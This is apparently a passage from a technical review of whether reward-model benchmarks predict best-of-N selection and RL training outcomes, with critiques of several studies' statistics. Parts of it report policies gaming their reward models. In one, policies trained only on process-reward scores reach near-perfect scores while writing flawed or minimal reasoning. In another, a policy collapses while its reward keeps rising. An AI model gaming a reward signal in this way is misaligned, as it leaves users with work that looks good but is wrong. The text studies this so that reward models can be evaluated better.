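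Wen and colleagues compared this share with the tested model's accuracy on RewardBench's answer pairs. The Spearman correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. They call the relationship weak because reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. Accuracy accounted for 57% of the variation (r²) under best-of-N and 41% under PPO. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 independent cases. The team also introduced only one kind of fault, random label noise. Real reward models also have systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers, and accuracy may predict the effects of those biases less well.

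One result seems to fit poorly with the theory that pairwise accuracy on the policy's own answers determines the best-of-N result at N = 2. Replacing RewardBench's answers with the policy's lowered the test's correlation with best-of-N results from 0.75 to 0.64, and raised its correlation with PPO results only from 0.61 to 0.65. A likely explanation is that label noise lowers a reward model's accuracy on answers from any source, so the choice of answers mattered little. Reward models with different biases could behave differently.

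The quality of the paired answers mattered more. Best-of-N results correlated best with accuracy on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one, while PPO results correlated best with accuracy on pairs of a very good answer and a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to tell good answers from even better ones. In their conference slides, they also report that more answers per prompt gave a higher correlation, and that with a fixed budget it was better to add answers than prompts.

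### Selection is easier to predict than training

Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick one right answer out of four, and compared those scores with best-of-16 results on seven other benchmarks. These benchmarks covered mathematics, code, instruction following, factual questions, reasoning and chat, and the 16 answers to each prompt came from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The average scores correlated at r = 0.87.

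If the 113 points were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from 0.82 to 0.91. The uncertainty is larger than that because many of the reward models came from the team's own training runs and differ only in settings, data or base model. The reward models also covered a wide range of quality, which makes a high correlation more likely. The ranking is likely to be less reliable for a developer choosing among five strong candidates.

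The link was stronger between related subjects. Scores on the maths part of RewardBench 2 predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and a code benchmark especially well. Scores on the factuality part correlated most strongly with the overall average. Results on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, were harder to predict, but they also correlated less with those on the other six benchmarks.

In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of answers and on lists in which one answer is better than at least two others. GPT-4 scored the answers' quality. They also used each reward model for best-of-5 selection on three outside benchmarks. Results on the lists generally predicted the selection results better than results on the pairs did, and results on RewardBench's pairs predicted them poorly.

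A reward model's success at picking the best of a few answers unsurprisingly predicts its success at picking the best of a few more, since the two tasks are nearly the same. The test and the outcome can differ much more when the reward model is used to train a policy. Zhou and colleagues did not run such training because they considered it too slow and unstable.

### Human votes on nine trained chatbots

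Frick and colleagues ran the most realistic training experiment. They chose nine popular general-purpose reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. The training set had 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from real chatbot conversations and 500 each from MMLU-Pro and MATH. Before training, the Llama model answered each prompt 16 times. For each reward model, they used its top pick as the chosen answer and a random answer from its ranking as the rejected one.

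The team then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes on these models and three untrained Llama models. The table compares the resulting Arena scores with pairwise accuracy on PPE's verified answers.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy, MATH | Accuracy, mean of five benchmarks | Arena score |
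|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.65 | 0.61 | 1172 |

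The untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178, so training with four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement. The best trained model scored 44 points higher than the worst, so users would prefer it in about 56% of votes between the two. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

Accuracy on PPE's human votes best predicted the Arena scores (r = 0.77). Among the tests on verified answers, pairwise accuracy and AUC were better predictors than the summary scores from the best-of-N curve, and MATH was the most informative benchmark.

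Nine points are too few to rank predictors precisely. The usual way to get an interval for r is to convert it to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.95. The other two rows below use correlations calculated from the published scores.

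| Predictor of the Arena score | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Accuracy on verified MATH answers | 0.75 | 0.17 to 0.94 |
| Mean accuracy on all five verified benchmarks | 0.60 | −0.10 to 0.90 |

These correlations depend a lot on one reward model, Athene-RM-70B. Without it, the correlation drops from 0.60 to 0.33 for the five-benchmark mean and from 0.75 to 0.61 for MATH.

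The same caution applies to two other findings. Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the Arena results. But they had picked reward models with high RewardBench scores, and differences within such a narrow range may mean little. They also found that a reward model's scores on its weaker categories of human votes predicted the Arena score better than its average did, with r reaching 0.80. They suggest that training exploits any area where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but they tried several ways of combining the categories on the same nine data points.

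#### Why the best-of-N scores may have done worse

Frick and colleagues' explanation is that best-of-N scores are sensitive to overoptimization, while their training method, DPO, left little room for it. DPO was off-policy in this setup, meaning the policy learned from a fixed set of answers sampled before training. If the policy began to write answers that the reward model would overrate, training couldn't reinforce them because the reward model never scored them. PPO scores new answers throughout training, so it can reinforce such a flaw repeatedly. Frick and colleagues therefore think best-of-N scores might be more useful to developers who train with methods like PPO.

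The selection in their experiment was also mild. Each chosen answer was the top pick from 16, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.8 nats from the original policy. If a reward model's faults appear only among the top 1% of answers, they would rarely show up in a draw of 16.

The AUC may also predict training results better because it is less noisy, since it uses the whole pool while the end score uses only one answer per prompt. This could be true even if the top pick matters more in principle.

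### PPO results that level off

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, using Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting policy. They averaged each trained policy's scores over nine benchmarks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data as their reward models scored 60.3.

The reward models that scored lowest on RewardBench 2 produced weaker policies. Above that level, scores no longer predicted policy quality, and reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their results don't show any decline later in training.

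Some reward models with top scores on RewardBench 2 hardly helped the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. They had been built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different descendant of the policy's base model. Performance also dropped when a reward model had been trained only on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Changing the penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't remove the problem. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy's lineage instead of downloading the finished model.

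But a reward model and the policy it trains don't always need to share a lineage. InternLM2-7B-Reward belongs to a different model family from Llama, yet it produced the third-best of the nine chatbots in Frick and colleagues' experiment. When Kim and colleagues trained a Mistral policy with PPO, the best result came from a reward model built on Qwen. Malik and colleagues' finding is a good reason to run a small training test before committing to a reward model, but developers can't use it to predict which combinations will fail.

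### Sixteen ways to build a maths benchmark

Kim and colleagues asked which kind of static benchmark best predicts how a reward model behaves under strong selection. They built 16 versions of a benchmark from the same 500 MATH problems, varying the sources of right and wrong answers and the scoring rules. They compared each version's results with γ, their measure of the gap between the score curve and the accuracy curve. The table gives r² for seven versions, with γ computed from accuracy.

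| Right answers | Wrong answers | What counts as success | r² with γ, Mistral policy | r² with γ, Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | One from GPT-4 before preference training | Right one scores higher | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o rewrite of the human solution | One from GPT-4 before preference training | Right one scores higher | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One from a randomly chosen model | Right one scores higher | 0.82 | 0.60 |
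| GPT-4o rewrite | One GPT-4o error in three styles | Right one beats all three | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Nine from mixed models | Right one beats all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from mixed models | Three from mixed models | All right ones beat all wrong ones | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Three from mixed models | Three from mixed models | Share of the nine pairs in the right order | 0.89 | 0.71 |

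The first row uses the maths pairs from RewardBench. Scores on them had almost no relation to γ, mainly because the right and wrong answers look so different. The right answers are human solutions, which average 219 tokens. OASST-RM-Pythia-1.4B, a small reward model, got 95.1% of these pairs right. It got only 20.2% right when the human solutions were replaced with GPT-4o rewrites, which average 407 tokens, and the wrong answers were left unchanged, so it seems to have been choosing the shorter answer.

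Using several wrong answers helped only if they were really different. Three restyled copies of one GPT-4o error gave an r² of at most 0.21, compared with 0.82 for a single wrong answer from a randomly chosen model on the Mistral policy. The two versions with the highest r² both require the reward model to rank right answers above every wrong one, so it fails if it overrates a single error. They therefore closely resemble the top-pick test, and γ itself comes from best-of-N curves.

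The best predictor of γ was not the best predictor of PPO. For the Mistral policy, the published results give the following r² values for the two scoring rules on the same mixed answers:

| Scoring rule | r² with γ | r² with accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All right answers beat all wrong ones | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Share of pairs in the right order | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Kim and colleagues attribute this to how the methods use scores. A best-of-N result depends only on the top answer, whereas PPO learns from the scores of all sampled answers, so a reward model that gets most comparisons right can still improve the policy. A benchmark tuned to match γ may therefore suit one way of using the reward model but not others.

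The explanation is sensible, but these numbers barely support it. They come from the same ten PPO runs as before, whose results differ so little that noise could explain much of the variation. For the Llama policy, with nine reward models, the r² values with PPO accuracy are 0.78 and 0.82, which rank the same way but are closer together. RewardBench's maths pairs much more clearly fail to predict PPO results. For the Mistral policy, r² between accuracy on those pairs and accuracy after PPO is below 0.01.

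### A perfect ranking can still train slowly

Theory gives a firmer reason why selection and training can disagree. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks answers perfectly is the best possible selector. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training with such a model can still be very slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually produces.

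Methods such as PPO and GRPO reinforce answers with above-average scores, so the policy hardly changes if all the scores are almost the same. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score on that prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to:

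(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

Suppose a policy produces four equally likely answers, two right and two wrong. A perfect ranker gives the right ones 0.51 and the wrong ones 0.49, so the variance is 0.0001. A cruder reward model gives 0.9 to both right answers and one wrong one, and 0.1 to the other wrong one. Its variance is 0.12, 1,200 times as large. The lower bound on the policy's training time is therefore about eleven times as high with the perfect ranker. Because this is only a lower bound, training with the cruder model could still be slow or reinforce the wrong behaviour.

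The researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding any information.

#### The experiment behind the theory

The researchers trained a small policy, Pythia-2.8B, with a policy-gradient method called RLOO. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold reward. They trained five new reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

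| | 100% from policy | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | Squeezed perfect ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 | 0.111 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.640 | 0.616 | 0.587 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.630 | 0.732 | 0.758 | 0.754 | 0.762 | 1.000 |

After one pass through the data, the correlation between reward variance and the increase in the gold reward was 0.83. For accuracy, the correlation was −0.28 on the policy's answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's answers. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

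The −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers results from including the squeezed ranker, an artificial model, and doesn't show that this accuracy is useless. It puts the five ordinary reward models in exactly the same order as variance does, so the two measures would have predicted the same ranking without the squeezed ranker. Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers puts the five in nearly the reverse order. For ordinary reward models, this experiment is therefore a stronger argument against testing on other models' answers than against measuring accuracy.

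High variance isn't enough either. In another experiment with four public reward models and several policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the gold reward didn't rise to match because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. The best of the four reward models also differed between policies. A developer can measure variance without labels, on the same sampled answers used for the best-of-N curve, so reporting both takes little extra work.

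#### Separate scores for selection and training

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) studies reward models that judge programs without running them, and reports one measure for best-of-N use and another for training. Each list contains two to five programs from a single language model, exactly one of which passes all its tests. The best-of-N measure is the share of lists on which the reward model picks that program. The training measure is Kendall's τ, which compares the reward model's ranking of the whole list with the ranking by share of tests passed. It is 1 when the two rankings match and about 0 when the reward model ranks at random.

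Judging reward models by their top pick leads to different training advice than judging them by how they order the list. When the wrong programs still passed 70% to 90% of their tests, one training recipe for a 14-billion-parameter reward model was most efficient for picking the correct program, and another was most efficient for ordering the list. Training on examples of wrong judgments improved top picks about equally at every model size, but improved ordering more in larger models.

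Venkatkrishna and colleagues choose not to judge reward models by the policies they train. They argue that a policy's results also depend on what it already knew and how well the optimisation went. This is a reasonable objection to noisy training runs, but it leaves them assuming that their ordering measure, Kendall's τ, is linked to training. Kendall's τ also ignores the size of score gaps, so a reward model that ranks answers perfectly but squeezes their scores close together would get a τ of 1 and still train a policy slowly.

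### Equal benchmark scores, opposite training results

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare two reward models that a benchmark can't distinguish. Both are generative, meaning they write out an analysis before naming the better answer. The researchers used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
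| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Policy after training | kept improving | collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, but with RRM-32B the policy's average score on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following fell sharply. The pairwise accuracies did not predict this overoptimization.

Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the written analyses. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to compare each analysis with a reference explanation and counted how often a correct verdict rested on the wrong reasons. On HelpSteer3, this happened in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The gap was about as large on the other two benchmarks. If a reward model prefers the better answer for its bullet points, a policy can learn to add bullet points without improving anything else.

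The comparison involves only two reward models, and they differ in other ways. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, which could have helped in the way Malik and colleagues describe. The measure of faulty reasoning also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the analyses against them. Gemini's rate of faulty reasoning on HelpSteer3 was 5.6%, less than half that of any other model tested, and some of this advantage may come from Gemini judging its own analyses.

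The experiment still shows that reward models can have nearly identical pairwise accuracy but opposite training results. It doesn't show whether a best-of-N curve would have predicted those results better, because all three tests used pairs and none used a pool of answers from the Qwen3-8B policy.

### From checkable tasks to chat and safety

Verified tests are most useful if a reward model that recognises correct maths also helps with tasks that no program can check. The best direct evidence for this comes from Frick and colleagues. Most of their training prompts were ordinary chatbot requests, and users voted on answers to their own questions. Accuracy on verified MATH answers still predicted the Arena scores about as well as accuracy on human votes did. When the team adjusted the Arena scores for answer style, the human-vote measures predicted them slightly less well, while the pairwise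 measures on verified answers predicted them as well as before. Verified accuracy may therefore be less sensitive to the way people's votes reward presentation. These results all come from the same nine reward models and one policy.

The synthetic study by Wen and colleagues also provides evidence on transfer between subjects, although its gold reward was a reward model, not a verifier. The table shows the Spearman correlations between accuracy on maths pairs and the results on each kind of prompt.

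| Prompts used for the outcome | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Chat | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Harder chat | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Code | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Safety | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Maths accuracy predicted selection results moderately well in every subject, but it predicted training results poorly even in maths. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO, since all of them change the same policy. The training method may explain why the PPO result differs from PPE's, because PPE's experiment used DPO on a fixed set of answers.

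Safety is the hardest case, partly because the outcome needs a judge. Kim and colleagues applied their mixed-answer design to code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 selection. For code, where unit tests decided the outcome, the design predicted results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers. For safety, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the policy had refused or complied on 200 prompts. The design's scores had a Spearman correlation above 0.6 with the outcome, but the linear relation was not statistically significant. RM-Bench's safety scores had a strong negative correlation with the outcome. With only nine reward models and a language model as the judge, neither safety result establishes much about how safe a trained policy would be.

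Zhou and colleagues report a sharper conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Among their top ten reward models, the rankings for the two goals had a correlation of −0.57, which they interpret as a trade-off. However, choosing the top ten tends to create such a pattern, because a model that is mediocre at one goal gets in only if it is very good at the other. Across all 19 models in their results, pairwise accuracy on the two goals has a correlation of about +0.70. Weak reward models tend to be weak at both, so a helpfulness test can help screen them out. A developer who cares about safety has to test the strongest candidates for harmlessness separately.

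## Experiments that change the input: does the reward model pick right answers for the right reasons?

A reward model that picks right answers might be following the algebra or recognising what a good solution usually looks like, and the best-of-N curve could be the same in both cases. To tell which, researchers keep the sampled answers and their verifier labels fixed, change the text that the reward model reads, and measure how often its new top pick passes the verifier.

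### Removing, swapping and cutting

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) changed the input on four maths benchmarks by removing the question, shuffling the questions so that each solution appeared under the wrong one, or cutting half of the solution's steps. Two Skywork process reward models picked among answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Two Llama-based reward models, one scoring whole answers and one scoring steps, picked among answers from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. The table gives the average accuracy of the picks in percent.

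| What the reward model reads | Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | Skywork 7B, N = 16 | Llama, whole answers, N = 8 | Llama, steps, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No selection) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Full solution, no question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question, first half of steps cut | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question, last half of steps cut | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
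| Full solution, wrong question | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

For Skywork 7B, the last two averages differ from the published 64.5 and 64.7, which don't match the paper's own scores on the four benchmarks.

Without the question, Skywork 7B kept 94% of its gain over no selection. The Llama model that scores whole answers kept 71%, losing 3 of its 10 points, which is harder to call a minor loss. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. A more charitable explanation is that a worked solution usually repeats much of the question. In the train-ticket example, a reader who hasn't seen the question can tell that £28 and £21 don't make £47, but not that halving the price of all five tickets is wrong.

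Shuffling the questions lowered accuracy the most for three of the four reward models, which is reasonable. A correct solution to one problem is a wrong answer to another, so a careful reward model should give every solution under the wrong question a low score and rank them in a close to arbitrary order. Accuracy for these three models fell roughly to the level without selection, which suggests that they do compare the solution with the question when they have one. Skywork 1.5B is more worrying because it kept about half of its gain under the wrong question. But that gain was only two points, and removing the question raised this model's accuracy on MATH at every N tested, so differences of a point mean little here.

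Cutting the last half of the steps removes the final answer, but the Llama model that scores whole answers still kept three quarters of its gain. The first half of a solution may already contain the step that decides the outcome, or it may just show that the policy was doing well on this attempt.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones, which changed Skywork 1.5B's scores even more than shuffling the questions did, especially on GSM8K. But they measured only the scores, which can change without changing the top pick.

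### The same answers in four formats

Gui and colleagues ran a similar test with much larger pools, using their 256 stored answers to each of 500 MATH problems. They gave two reward models the same answers in four formats. The table shows the loss from the best N to N = 256, in percentage points.

| Input | Tulu-3 8B: pairwise accuracy | Best N | Loss | Skywork Qwen3-4B: pairwise accuracy | Best N | Loss |
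|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | 64 | 0.5 | 0.812 | 256 | none |
| Answer alone | 0.581 | 4 | 6.0 | 0.799 | 256 | none |
| Placeholder and answer | 0.698 | 96 | 0.8 | 0.792 | 256 | none |
| Wrong question and answer | 0.613 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.639 | 8 | 2.3 |

Only the 6.0-point loss is statistically supported, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 8.8. The missing question may not be the only cause of that loss, because the answer-alone format also changed the answer's role in the chat template. Reward models like these read a conversation in a template that marks some text as the user's message and some as the assistant's reply. In the answer-alone format, the answer was the user's message and there was no reply.

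The placeholder format separates the two changes by keeping the template, with "[Question omitted]" as the user's message and the answer as the reply. With this format, Tulu's decline disappeared. Its pairwise accuracy was 4 points lower than with the question, and moving the answer into the user's message lowered it by another 12. The template therefore seems to account for most of the damage, but no format tested the template alone by keeping the question and putting the answer in the wrong place.

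In the answer-alone format, the 1% of answers that Tulu scored highest were shorter than the rest, had fewer equations and were less likely to contain a marked final answer. With the placeholder, the top 1% were more likely than the rest to contain a marked final answer. On GSM8K, the answer-alone format also lowered Tulu's pairwise accuracy, from 0.726 to 0.569, but no supported decline followed.

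A developer who formats the input wrongly could produce what looks like overoptimization and blame the reward model. The same problem may affect the results of Xu and colleagues, who describe their no-question input as the solution alone. Removing the question hardly affected Skywork Qwen3-4B in either format, and its curve kept rising up to N = 256.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) paired solutions with unrelated questions and scored them with two process reward models. Scores from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B typically fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B barely changed. The Qwen model was trained to find the first wrong step, and a solution to a different question can have no wrong steps. Best-of-N wouldn't reveal this insensitivity to the question unless the policy sometimes answered the wrong question.

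### Right answers with faulty steps

A verifier that compares only final answers passes a solution with a faulty step if the final answer is right. To find out how common such solutions are, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts with doctoral-level mathematical training read solutions written by twelve language models. The experts marked the first wrong step or recorded that there was none. The team kept a solution only if at least three of up to five experts agreed, and discarded about 30% of the solutions under this rule.

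Among the solutions with right final answers, the share with a faulty step rose steeply with difficulty:

| Source of the problems | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

The twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so current policies may have lower rates. The experts also counted a missing justification as an error, a stricter standard than many readers would apply.

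*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports almost the opposite for MATH, where it finds that right answers with invalid reasoning are extremely rare. Its explanation is that a maths problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom reaches the right one. But the study used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the reasoning, and language models are prone to missing faults in a solution when its answer is right.

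Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, measured this tendency directly. They damaged the reasoning in correct solutions without changing the answer, by shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, removing a premise from the question, or substituting a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions when the answer was also wrong. When the answer was right, Claude Fable 5 caught the most, at 83.4%, while GPT 5 caught 51.6% and o1 only 25.2%. Process reward models failed in similar ways, even though they are trained to judge steps.

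Human participants caught 74.5%, but on an easier set of problems drawn from GSM8K, so they weren't necessarily better than the best models. People were also close to chance on solutions with a deleted step, so some of the models' failures may come from filling in an obvious gap. That can't explain all the failures, because the final answer itself influenced how the models judged the steps. When Sun and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the right final answer with that of a wrong one in four open models, the models' verdicts often flipped.

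*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to the training data. Even a failed solution usually contains several correct steps before the first mistake, so labels for correct steps outnumber labels for wrong ones. Reward models trained on such data tend to give high scores to plausible but wrong steps.

### Why best-of-N can favour a lenient reward model

Suppose a policy gives eight answers to a hard problem. One reaches the right final number through an invalid step, and the other seven are wrong. A strict process reward model gives all eight low scores and may pick any of them. A lenient one that recognises the right number picks that answer and passes. Best-of-N therefore scores the lenient model higher on average, even though it ignored the kind of error it was trained to find.

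Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, encountered this while building their own reward models. They compared three ways of labelling steps for training. The cheapest, Monte Carlo estimation, has a language model finish the solution eight times from a given step and counts the step as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. In the other two, a language model or a person judges each step. The team tested the reward models with best-of-8 on seven maths benchmarks, and with ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, so a model that approves every solution scores 0.

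| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Humans | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the three reward models in opposite orders. However, the best-of-8 ranking rests on a difference of one percentage point, and all three models did worse than majority voting, which got 66.2%. A fourth model, trained on an older and smaller Monte Carlo dataset, came last on both tests. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that best-of-N favors lenient reward models, but much better evidence that best-of-8 can miss large differences in how well reward models find errors.

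Results for other reward models support this:

| Reward model | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 64.9% | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (human labels) | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (scores whole answers) | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 78.3 |

The first two models tie on best-of-8, although one is about twice as good at finding errors. The last two are the team's finished reward models, trained only on examples where Monte Carlo estimation and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. They lead the other process reward models on both tests, so a model can pick right answers without ignoring faulty steps. The two scores have a correlation of 0.84 across all 11 process reward models in the published results, but 0.33 without the team's two finished models.

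ProcessBench also contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and a faulty step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found the error in 56% of them, and the model trained on human labels found it in 28%. The eight other models of similar or smaller size found it in 1% to 21%. Some of these seem to work much like reward models that score whole answers. For four of them, including both EurusPRM models, the lowest step score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in over 40% of solutions.

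Best-of-N results for process reward models also depend on how one combines the step scores. Zhang and colleagues multiplied them in the comparisons above. Using only the last step's score worked better for models trained with Monte Carlo estimation, since each of their scores estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. It worked worse for models trained on human or language-model judgements. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting a step-level score alongside outcome accuracy because the two measure different abilities.

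### When the reason matters

The reward model's reasons may not matter to someone who only needs a final answer. If a superficial cue reliably predicts right answers from this policy on this kind of problem, selecting by the cue works, and the best-of-N curve measures how well. The reasons matter more when a student will read the working. They also matter more when the developer changes the policy or the type of problem, because the cue may stop predicting right answers.

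Training a policy on a reward model's scores is riskier still. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME competition problems, using only the scores of process reward models. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy stayed below 4%. A policy that small would solve few AIME problems anyway, so the low accuracy alone proves little, but a sound reward model would not have given its failed attempts nearly perfect scores. The policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning when trained with the Skywork reward model, and to avoid errors by writing very little and not engaging with the problem when trained with the Qwen one.

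That Qwen reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, did well on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench. So a good step-level score is better evidence than a good best-of-N score that a reward model can find errors, but it doesn't make the model safe to train against. ProcessBench contains mistakes that policies made while trying to solve problems, whereas training pushes the policy toward whatever text the reward model overrates, including text that hardly attempts a solution.

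## Audits of the verifiers: false passes, false fails and what they do to the ranking

Every best-of-N result so far depends on a verifier's labels, and verifiers make mistakes. A false pass is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false fail is a right answer that it rejects. These mistakes can change the ranking of reward models if they are more common among one model's picks than another's.

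### Errors that are equally common for every reward model

Let a be the share of wrong picks that pass and b the share of right picks that fail. If a reward model picks a right answer with probability V, its pick passes with probability:

measured value = (1 − b)V + a(1 − V) = a + (1 − a − b)V

If the verifier's false-pass rate a and false-fail rate b are the same for every reward model and add up to less than 1, the ranking stays the same and each gap is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, true pass rates of 0.80 and 0.70 are measured as 0.73 and 0.645, so a 10-point lead shrinks to 8.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning and gives the same formula for rewards. In training, the factor 1 − a − b scales the learning signal, and random errors mostly slow learning down.

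The oracle ceiling is more sensitive to false passes because each extra answer adds another chance of one. On a prompt that the policy never solves, the true ceiling is 0, but with a = 0.05, the chance that at least one of 32 wrong answers passes is 1 − 0.95^32, or 81%. A tester who trusted these labels would fault reward models for not picking a right answer when there was none to pick.

Pair tests with verifier labels have the same problem. Suppose 10% of answers are right and the error rates are as above. Then 9% of all answers are right and pass, and 4.5% are wrong and pass, so a third of the answers that pass are wrong. If the verifier's errors are unrelated to the reward model's scores, a true pairwise accuracy of 0.80 is measured as 0.70.

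### Answer matching in mathematics

Programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared openly available language models, used to look for the final answer in one fixed sentence. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when the company regraded all 3,751 models with a better checker, Math-Verify, the average score on 1,324 hard MATH problems rose by 4.66 points and the top 20 changed drastically. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models usually put the answer in a box that the old checker couldn't read. The false fails had penalised models for how they formatted answers, which differed between model families.

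Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers that passed were right, but only 86% of the right answers passed on average, and only 78% on the hardest of the four maths datasets. The checkers rejected right answers from stronger models more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the complex problems that only such models can solve. A checker that worked well with a weaker policy may therefore need a new audit before it is used with a stronger one.

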